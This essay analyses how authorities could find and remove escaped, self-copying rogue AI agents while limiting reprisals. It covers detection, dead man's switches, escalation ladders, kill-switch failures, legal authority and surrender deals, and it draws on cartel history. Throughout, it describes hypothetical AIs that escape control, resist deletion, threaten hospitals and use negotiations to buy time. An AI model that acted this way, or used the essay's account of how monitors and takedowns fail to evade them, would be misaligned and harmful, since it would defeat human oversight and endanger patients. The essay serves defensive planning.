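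The test would need many runs. After 300 runs without a deletion, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, if fifty rogue copies could each reach a hospital and decided independently, there would be a 39 per cent chance of at least one vengeful attack. To show that the chance is no more than about 5 per cent, researchers would have to rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, which takes roughly 3,000 runs without a deletion.

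## Ordering and timing a takedown to limit reprisals

Planners cannot learn from existing tests how likely a rogue AI is to retaliate, but they can still limit the damage by choosing what to learn first, what to protect, how quickly to remove the AI's copies and how to answer a threat. These options are easier to compare in a hypothetical case where a rogue AI runs as 1,000 copies and one in ten of them can cause serious harm, such as wiping a hospital's records.

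### Mapping what the copies can reach

Investigators first need to know which systems the copies can damage and whether any of that damage would happen automatically. Logs from hijacked machines may show which passwords the copies have used and which systems they have entered. Reading logs is safer than scanning, which set off the Storm botnet's attacks. Investigators also need to know what triggers any dead man's switch, because disconnecting a machine can disarm one switch and set off another, as the Shai-Hulud worms showed.

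They should also estimate how many copies they have missed. Ecologists do this with wild animals by comparing two separate counts. Suppose a search of hosting companies' billing records finds 800 copies, and a search of network traffic finds 750, including 600 of the same ones. The second search found three-quarters of the copies on the first list. If it also found three-quarters of all copies, there are 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 950, so about 50 copies, or 5 per cent, are still hidden.

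This works only if the searches are independent. A copy that pays no bills and sends little traffic may escape both, making the true number higher than the estimate. Repeating the same search doesn't solve the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The same 20 attacks escaped every run, and the monitoring caught only eight in every run.

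If a copy turns up on a kind of machine that neither search covered, or logs in to a hospital that isn't on the list, the map is incomplete. Investigators must then weigh the value of a better map against the time needed to make one. If a capable system has only just escaped and has no backups elsewhere, they should probably act on a poor map. Gruetzemacher calls the short period when a system is in this position the "self-exfiltration window".

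### Establishing who is responsible

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows how important it is to know who the attacker is. The two-hour exercise was run four times with about 50 officials, former officials and analysts, and Smith and colleagues published the results in October 2025. In the first half, participants learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

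While the attacker was unknown, participants favoured responses that a government could not easily pursue at the same time. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

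Participants also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But isolating a data centre could set off a dead man's switch, so defenders should check for one first.

The exercise suggests that a plan for removing a rogue AI will be of little use while the officials who must approve it suspect a foreign state of the attack. It doesn't show how often real governments would be divided as the participants were, because the scenario hid the attacker's identity on purpose and Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions without counting who favoured what.

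Investigators may notice from an attacker's habits that they have misidentified it. A supposed AI may be a group of people if it goes quiet at night and on one country's public holidays, or if its money ends up in somebody's personal bank account.

### Protecting the targets

Once defenders know that the copies can reach six hospitals, they can make an attack on those hospitals less damaging. This is deterrence by denial, and it doesn't depend on the AI's motives. An offline backup limits the harm whether a copy attacks for revenge, leverage or money, or a switch fires by accident.

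Participants in the RAND exercise wanted to protect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which systems those were, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad list of critical sectors. A campaign that has mapped which systems the copies can access can use a much shorter list.

The order of protective work matters because some of it is visible to the copies. Hospitals can make offline backups and practise working on paper without alerting them. Changing passwords would alert the copies and put pressure on them to use their access before they lose it, so hospitals should not change passwords until the moment of the takedown.

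Protecting likely targets in secret reduces the harm from reprisals but doesn't deter them. Announcing the protection just before a takedown might deter reprisals, but it would also warn the rogue agents that something is coming. Hospitals can avoid this problem by publicising their backups long before there are any rogue agents to take down.

Protection can fail because a backup is incomplete or takes too long to restore. A hospital can check for both problems by restoring one ward's records and timing the work. If that takes three days and the plan allowed three hours, the takedown may have to wait. The copies might also turn to easier targets, and attempts to log in at clinics and laboratories that aren't on the list would be the warning sign.

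### Gruetzemacher's ladder

The next choice is whether to remove the copies in steps or all at once. Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of three classes of measures to use against a hostile AI.

| Class | Measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue one | Up to a single facility |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinating with other countries | Many facilities or whole regions |
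| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Critical infrastructure as a whole |

Each higher step on the ladder needs approval from more senior officials and stays in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows the ladder from nuclear strategy, where gradual steps show resolve and leave the other side room to back down. In Gruetzemacher's view, the AI version is meant less to send signals than to keep the response proportionate and ensure that the right people authorise it.

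Being able to back down therefore mainly helps the authorities. If isolating one data centre ends the problem, or the suspected rogue AI turns out to be a criminal using AI tools, the authorities can stop before doing more damage. The AI's copies still face the next step unless the authorities offer them terms.

The first step warns the remaining copies, which can then move to new machines, steal more passwords, set switches and study how the defenders found the others. The response may also have to jump from isolating one data centre to a wide network disruption, because Gruetzemacher expects an incident too big for one data centre to involve far more than two or three.

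A planner can tell that the warning is doing harm if each step finds fewer copies than the map predicted. For example, if the map shows 200 copies at one hosting company and only 120 are there when the company closes the accounts, the other 80 have probably moved.

### Removing the copies all at once

A simultaneous operation gives most copies no time to react, but it will probably miss some. In the invented case, it removes the 950 known copies and misses 50, of which five can cause serious harm. If each of those five independently has a one in ten chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The table shows how that chance changes with the circumstances.

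| Situation | Dangerous copies missed | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| The operation misses 5% of every kind of copy | 5 | 41% |
| Hospitals have already closed off four-fifths of the dangerous access | 1 | 10% |
| Dangerous copies hide better, so it misses 20% of them | 20 | 88% |
| Planning takes two weeks and the population doubles weekly | 20 | 88% |

If the copies all decide alike, the chance of any attack is 10 per cent in every row, but then every dangerous survivor attacks.

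A gradual operation might remove 200 copies a day for five days. The number of dangerous copies still running would be 80 after the first day, then 60, 40 and 20, and those copies would know about the campaign. Adding these up gives 200 occasions on which a dangerous copy could attack. Even if the operation eventually finds every copy, it is safer than the simultaneous one only if the chance of an attack on each occasion is below about 1 in 380. Copies that expect to survive might attack that rarely on the first day, when hiding still looks worthwhile. By the fourth day they would have much less reason to hold back.

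On these numbers, surprise is clearly better, but it depends on secrecy. If twenty hosting companies have to know the plan and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 33 per cent. The defenders would notice a leak if copies started moving or multiplying shortly before the agreed time, and should decide beforehand whether to launch early in that case.

Combining the two methods is probably best. About 95 of the 950 known copies can cause serious harm. The defenders could remove those 95 at the same moment as the hospitals change their passwords, then remove the other 855 in steps. If only four hosting companies run the dangerous copies, the chance of a leak falls to about 8 per cent. But a harmless copy can become dangerous if another copy has passed it a password that investigators don't know about. If any of the 855 starts using access it has never used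 before, the defenders should remove all the remaining copies at once.

### Why campaigns can't match OpenAI's halt system

A simultaneous halt is already possible inside one company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the company's research jobs that run a model. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends that automatic emergency switches disconnect the AI if anything compromises them.

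The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Defenders should therefore rehearse the whole sequence, from alert to confirmed halt.

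OpenAI can act quickly because it controls the machines and knows what runs on them. A copy on a hijacked server abroad isn't connected to OpenAI's system, so somebody has to find it, identify the server's owner and persuade or compel that owner to act. If any of these steps fails, the copy keeps running, whereas a job inside OpenAI would stop.

A campaign can recover some of this speed by having hosting companies act at an agreed time. If forty companies each act when they receive a request, and the slowest takes two hours, copies hosted by that company may have nearly two hours' warning. If all forty agree to close the accounts at three in the morning, the warning may shrink to minutes.

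A more ambitious idea is to build control into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed computer chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips, and that existing versions need better protection against tampering. The mechanism would also not affect the ordinary chips already in use.

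### If a threat arrives

Before the takedown, defenders should decide how to respond to a threat, because they may have only minutes to act once it arrives. In the RAND exercise, participants who didn't know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards aggressive action, even if it would be disruptive. A vague threat could therefore provoke the crackdown that the copies want to avoid. A written plan makes defenders less likely to panic or give in.

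Investigators should start by checking whether the threat is real. If the threat is against a hospital, staff there can look for unfamiliar logins and programs. A copy that can quote yesterday's admissions can evidently read the records, though it may not be able to delete them. If investigators find a switch, they should try to disarm it, but there may be another.

The harder decision is whether to pause while this work goes on. Suppose the defenders see a 30 per cent chance that a working switch exists, a reprisal would do 50 units of harm, and they could disarm the switch 60 per cent of the time. If they go ahead immediately, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.4 × 50, or 6. If another day's work raises the chance of disarming it to 80 per cent, the expected harm falls to 3, so the pause is worthwhile if a day's delay does less than 3 units of harm. If a second day would raise the chance only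 to 85 per cent, it would prevent just 0.75 units more. The defenders should probably proceed at that point, since a population of agents that doubles every week grows by about 10 per cent a day.

A pause should therefore have a fixed end and stop only the steps that might set off the reprisal. Mapping and protection can continue. The pause is failing if the population grows faster than expected, or if other copies start making their own threats, which may mean they have learned that threats work.

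For its own models, OpenAI requires responders to pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports. This suits a company because a needless pause only delays some work. In an eradication campaign, going ahead with a takedown may trigger a reprisal, while waiting lets the copies spread. Neither is a safe default, so someone must have clear authority to choose between them.

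American law doesn't yet settle who would decide whether to proceed with a takedown after a threat. The AI Kill Switch Act would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch (Stan, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, 2026), but it would not set out whether a threatened hospital or hosting company should proceed. Frazier argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

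### When the campaign would do more harm than the reprisal

In the invented case, the five dangerous survivors would carry out half an attack on average. If each attack wipes one hospital's records and does $50 million in damage, the expected loss is $25 million. Good backups might cut those figures to $5 million and $2.5 million. A regional network shutdown costing $500 million would be a poor way to prevent either loss, even if it worked perfectly. It could make sense only if the copies threatened much greater harm in some other way.

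Gruetzemacher suggests a similar test for the ladder, under which authorities would use a class of measures only when the incident does roughly as much damage as those measures would. The incident would have to be catastrophic to justify Class 2 measures, because a power shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

Vermeer's three options for fighting a worldwide rogue AI are also meant for catastrophes. All three have serious drawbacks, and two could make reprisals worse.

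A **nuclear electromagnetic pulse** can damage electronics on the ground, but the buildings that house large computers would block part of it. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power and communications that people would need to fight any surviving copies of the AI.

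**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer thinks the most practical way to shut down the internet might be to target the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are based in the United States. But stored copies of those addresses would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, so defenders would have to finish the eradication without the internet. It would also cut off many copies of the AI at about the same time. Any switches set to trigger on lost contact might then go off together, when hospitals would find it hardest to call for help.

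**Specialised AI tools.** What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread widely and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and remove its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain speculative. A hunter could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, and its makers could then lose control of it too. It could also trigger a dead man's switch by removing the copy that keeps the switch from firing. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, because they can't cut off an AI's power or networks quickly.

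Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and the nuclear option only as a last resort. This order starts with the least destructive option but, like any gradual escalation, gives the copies warning.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not lawfully cut off a rogue AI's electricity quickly. A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that the authorities can identify. Even then, if the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. A local blackout could therefore cut power to nearby homes without stopping the AI.

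Vermeer assumed that the United States would have to act alone and at short notice, which is partly why the options look so bad. With preparation, governments and companies could coordinate local and regional action that does far less damage. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted to have a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, and a means of communication that the AI could not compromise, in place before a crisis. A campaign that relies on surprise needs secure communication even if every copy of the AI is in one country, since the copies might be reading the defenders' messages.

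## Offering a hunted agent something to lose

Backups and surprise limit the damage a rogue AI can do, but they don't give its copies a reason to hold back. If the hunters will delete a copy just for escaping, it is no worse off if it also wipes six hospitals' records.

Marginal deterrence means keeping some penalty in reserve, so that an offender still has a reason not to do worse. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who argued in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that if two crimes carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the more harmful one when it offers a greater advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974), where he wrote that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

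Stigler's rule is that the expected punishment, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, should rise with the gain from a crime. A state that already imposes the maximum penalty for everything can still follow the rule by pursuing the worst offenders harder. Hunters could do the same. In the earlier example, a copy that drew attention by attacking a hospital lost about 3.4, even though the penalty was deletion whether it attacked or not. This works only while quiet copies are fairly safe. Near the end of a campaign, every copy faces the same high risk of deletion whether it attacks or stays quiet. After that, only a milder penalty for some copies can give them a reason to hold back.

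Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out the best penalties when the police monitor every offence at the same rate. They found that for minor offences, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. Planners of an eradication campaign could not permit escape, but they could treat a copy that only hid more leniently than one that threatened patients.

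### Why some crackdowns made cartels more violent

The best human evidence comes from drug wars. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing compared Mexico, Brazil and Colombia to find out why cartels fight governments they don't want to replace. Most traffickers hide and pay bribes, because fighting usually brings more soldiers and police down on them. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, Lessing (2014) argues that cartels have more reason to fight when the state attacks all of them equally hard, because fighting then brings little extra punishment. He calls repression "conditional" when it falls more heavily on cartels that fight.

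The army campaign that Mexico began in 2006 treated all the cartels alike. Over the next six years, violence between the cartels and the state increased ninefold. In Rio de Janeiro, police killed 1,330 civilians in 2007. Starting in 2008, the state government announced in advance which slums its forces would occupy and put reducing violence ahead of ending the drug trade. By 2012, violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68 per cent.

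One of the slums, Complexo do Alemão, had between 500 and more than 1,000 armed traffickers. When state forces took it in November 2010, they made at most two dozen arrests. In *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War*, Lessing (2012) thinks the authorities probably let most of the traffickers flee or disarm.

This comparison covers only a few places, and they differ in many ways. Mexico's cartels were also fighting each other after losing their leaders, and Rio's improvement didn't last. Lessing's explanation also depends on corruption. A crackdown lets corrupt police demand larger bribes, and cartels use threats to bring them down. A rogue AI hunted by hosting companies would have no bribes to negotiate. Only the simpler point carries over, that an opponent gains nothing from restraint if the hunters treat it the same way regardless.

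Rio could also count it as a success when traffickers hid their guns and went on selling drugs, because its policy was meant to reduce violence. But in an eradication campaign, quiet copies are still targets, and they are harder to find than noisy ones. The hunters can't promise to leave them alone without giving up the campaign, so they would have to offer something to copies that surrender. Colombia made this kind of offer to the drug lord Pablo Escobar.

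### Escobar's surrender and escape

In 1982 Escobar, who led Medellín's drug traffickers, was elected an alternate member of Colombia's Congress. The justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced him as a trafficker and had him expelled, and in April 1984 Escobar had Lara Bonilla murdered. President Belisario Betancur had opposed extraditing traffickers to the United States, but at the minister's funeral he announced that he would extradite them.

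Escobar and his partners, calling themselves the Extraditables, then fought to make extradition illegal. Escobar had the leading presidential candidate, Luis Carlos Galán, killed in August 1989. He also bombed the headquarters of the intelligence agency and offered several thousand dollars for each policeman killed. Investigators attribute an airliner bombing that killed 110 people to him. In a 1986 statement quoted by Lessing, the Extraditables promised to suspend their attacks as soon as the law prohibited extradition.

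César Gaviria, who took Galán's place as candidate, became president in 1990 and offered concessions to traffickers who turned themselves in. Soon after he took office, Escobar began taking hostages, among them a former president's daughter and the editor of the country's leading newspaper. The two sides bargained for nearly nine months over Escobar's confession, his protection from extradition and the conditions of his imprisonment, though the government said there was nothing to negotiate. When a new constitution banned extradition in 1991, Escobar surrendered at once, on condition that he could more or less build his own prison.

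He went on running his business from inside. The government knew this but acted only after he had a disloyal associate brought to the prison and murdered him there. When officials tried to move him somewhere more secure in 1992, he escaped easily. State forces killed him in December 1993.

Accounts differ on whether the surrender reduced violence, even within Lessing's own work. According to InSight Crime, a news site that covers organised crime, Lessing argues in a later book that the policy contained Escobar's violence until he escaped. In the 2012 thesis, Lessing reports that violence continued while Escobar was in prison. Both accounts could be true if the surrender ended only some kinds of violence. Escobar no longer had a reason to terrorise politicians over extradition, but he still used killings to control officials and associates.

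Before Escobar got his terms, he had watched the government make generous offers to guerrillas it couldn't defeat, and he apparently concluded that it would do the same for him. Lessing uses the term "inverse conditionality" for a crackdown that the state will ease only in response to more fighting. A rogue AI would likewise learn that attacks bring better terms if its hunters improved their offer every time it locked a hospital's records. The hunters should therefore set their terms before any threat arrives and make them worse after an attack.

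### What the hunters could offer

What would tempt an AI depends on what it wants, and Hao and Ho's experiments suggest that this can vary even between models with the same abilities.

| Offer | An agent that might accept | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Storing its weights instead of deleting them | One that identifies with its weights | A stored model can't pursue a goal |
| Running it under supervision | One that cares about its running process or wants to keep working | It might escape again |
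| Giving it part of what it wants | One with a modest goal | Some goals are harmful or have no limit |

Some goals would be easy to satisfy. An agent that escaped because it wanted to finish a coding task could finish it on an isolated machine. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, argue for offering misaligned AIs something in return for revealing themselves and cooperating. They expect an AI strong enough to take over the world to refuse, while a weaker one might accept because it has no better option. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* adds that AIs with limited wants could be won over with especially little. An agent that always wants more computing power would be much harder to satisfy, since whatever the hunters gave it would be a small part of what it might win by staying free.

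Suppose surrender is worth 4 to the cornered agent from the earlier model, compared with 1 for doing nothing in its last step. The agent would then fight only if its chance of winning were above 56 per cent, rather than 22 per cent. The offer matters even more when a doomed copy would otherwise lose nothing by wiping a hospital's records. If wiping them means losing the offer, the copy gives up 3, so a stray instruction is much less likely to lead it to wipe them.

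A copy that feels safe, such as the well-hidden one whose future was worth 8.5, would reject the same offer. Surrender is the better choice only when the risk of removal exceeds about 17 per cent per step, so an offer cannot replace an effective hunt.

### Existing promises to keep model weights

Anthropic already promises something like the first offer in the table. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it commits to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It made this commitment partly for safety, because some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but it doesn't promise to act on them.

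An August 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page repeats the commitment. Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, which also has a place to publish essays. Anthropic does not commit to doing this for other models. When Anthropic made the original commitment, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

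The promise leaves out experimental models that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much. It also doesn't mention escaped copies. A rogue copy may have retrained itself or built up months of notes, and Anthropic's stored version would contain none of this. If the copy cares about how it has changed since escaping, the stored weights may not reassure it much.

The commitment also provides no marginal deterrence, because Anthropic keeps the weights however the model behaves. A copy that identifies with its weights may mind deletion less, and so have less reason to fight, but it can't lose the stored weights by attacking a hospital. To give it something to lose, the hunters would have to promise a further benefit that depends on its behaviour, such as running the model again. Threatening to delete the stored weights would also give it a reason to hold back, but would teach other models not to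 trust the company's promises.

### Rewarding surrender without rewarding escape

Offering escaped agents good terms may encourage other agents to escape. Suppose an agent values staying under its developer's control at 5, getting away for good at 10 and being deleted at 0. If it escapes, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting away for good, and otherwise the hunters corner it. If they would then delete it, escaping is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3, so it stays. If they would instead accept its surrender on terms it values at 4, escaping is worth 3 + 0.7 × 4, or 5.8, so it leaves.

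Terms worth less than about 2.9 wouldn't tempt the agent to escape, and terms worth more than 1 would still be better for a cornered copy than waiting for removal. Terms between those values would therefore reward surrender without making escape worthwhile. No such terms exist if the agent has an even chance of getting away, because escaping is then worth 5 even if capture means immediate deletion, and any offer at all would make escape the better choice. The developer would then have to make escape harder or staying more attractive.

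Surrendered agents should therefore be treated less well than agents that never escaped. A developer might keep running an obedient model after retiring it, store a model that escaped but surrendered without harming anyone, and delete one that attacked a hospital.

### Whether the agent would believe the promise

A copy that surrenders cannot make the hunters keep their word. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will keep a promise worth 4, surrendering is worth 2 to it, and it would fight if it had a 33 per cent chance of winning. If it thinks the chance that they will keep the promise is below one in four, surrendering is worth less to it than doing nothing.

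Escobar dealt with this problem by waiting for a constitutional ban on extradition and insisting on a prison he could control, rather than relying on the president's word. His control of the prison also made the arrangement collapse. If an AI demanded control over its own confinement, the hunters couldn't safely agree. Colombia later removed the constitutional ban and extradited the leaders of the Cali cartel, who had mostly avoided violence.

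Promises that cost little to keep are easier to believe, because the hunters gain little by breaking them. Storing a model's weights costs very little, but running it under supervision for years requires staff and computing power, and somebody would eventually want to stop paying. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon, rather than deals that depend on long-term promises. For example, a copy with access to six hospitals could give up its access to one in return for an hour's work on its own project, then repeat the exchange for the other five.

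The copy would still have to trust evidence that the hunters control. They could fake the record of the work, and after the sixth exchange they would no longer need the copy. Their best reason to be honest is their reputation with future rogue AIs. That reason only holds if those AIs can find out what happened, so the hunters should let outsiders confirm that they kept the agreement.

### Surrender by one copy among many

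Escobar could call off his own organisation, but in a population of 300 copies, perhaps none can surrender for the others. The hunters could make the same offer to each copy separately, much as Colombia's policy was open to any trafficker who turned himself in.

Suppose that 30 of the 300 copies can reach a hospital, and each of those 30 has a one in ten chance of attacking before the hunters remove it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is about 96 per cent. If nine in ten copies surrender, and the dangerous ones surrender at the same rate as the rest, three dangerous copies remain and the chance falls to 27 per cent. An offer that only some copies accept is therefore still valuable, particularly if the copies that surrender know where the others are.

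But copies are easy to make, so a population could create ten more, hand them in for the reward and carry on as before. The hunters could prevent this by making one offer for the whole model, such as a promise to run its stored weights again, and withdrawing it if any copy attacks. Copies that share a goal would then have a reason to restrain each other. If each copy cares only about itself, it would have no such reason, and a peaceful copy could lose its reward because another one attacked. In that case, separate offers to each copy work better, provided the hunters can tell which copies did the harm.

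### Using the talks to gain time

An agent may negotiate only to delay the takedown, and a population of agents that doubles every week gains a lot from delay. Nine months of bargaining, as in Colombia, would be too long.

But the hunters don't have to bargain. They can state their terms once, set a deadline of a few hours and continue the takedown in the meantime. They can also require a copy to show good faith by weakening itself, for example by giving up a working password or the location of a backup. If the number of copies keeps growing during the talks, the hunters should treat the talks as a trick, or at least conclude that the copy they're talking to can't make commitments for the others.

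Offering terms to copies that don't know about the campaign would reveal it to them. Publishing the terms long before any AI escapes would avoid this, and models might learn them in training. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI companies train models on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary the war plans. That concern doesn't apply to surrender terms, which work only if the adversary knows them.

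### Salib and Goldstein's case for legal rights

The offers so far apply to an AI that has already escaped. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs something to lose long before any escape. Their model has two players, humanity and a misaligned AI, and each decides whether to attack the other. Each cell of the table lists humanity's payoff first and the AI's second.

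| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening the AI with fines or other legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off would solve this. Such a right protects the AI but leaves people worse off, so the AI would expect them to violate it when it became inconvenient. They prefer the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because these let both sides gain. An AI might trade a new medicine for computing power, for example. A court can also take property from an AI without destroying the AI, which restores marginal deterrence.

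People could still pass a law to confiscate the AI's property. Salib and Goldstein reply that this would end the trade, which over many exchanges could become worth more than whatever people seized. In their table, a successful surprise attack gains 2,000 compared with peace, so trade would have to be worth more than 2,000 to each side to outweigh that gain. Even if trade were worth 3,000, each side would do better to keep the peace only if it thought the other was more likely to do the same than to attack.

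That condition doesn't hold during an eradication campaign, because the agent knows the hunters are already attacking. Salib and Goldstein are also writing about an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity and valuable enough to trade with. A few hundred copies of a model that anyone can rent have little to offer except their own surrender and information about other copies. Legal rights might give some AIs less reason to escape, but are unlikely to help once hunters are closing accounts.

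### Agents that may be impossible to deter

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggest that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour, and they think a highly capable AI acting to preserve itself is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might stop working.

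The argument about incentives is unconvincing, because an AI that wants to preserve itself has a reason to care about threats to destroy it, and a highly capable one should be able to weigh them. The argument about lost leverage is better. If people can't reach an AI's power supply or computers, they can't threaten it with much, and it doesn't need anything they might offer. Generous and colleagues themselves consider such an AI unlikely in the near term. Copies that depend on rented and hijacked servers are in a much weaker position, and the hunters can still threaten or bargain with them.

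Some much weaker agents may also be impossible to deter. An agent won't respond to a threat or an offer if it doesn't notice that anyone is hunting it, or if it believes nothing the hunters tell it. If a terrorist set an agent loose to destroy hospital records, the hunters can't let it do that, and storing its weights would not make up for failing. Against agents like these, the hunters have to rely on surprise and on protecting likely targets such as hospitals.
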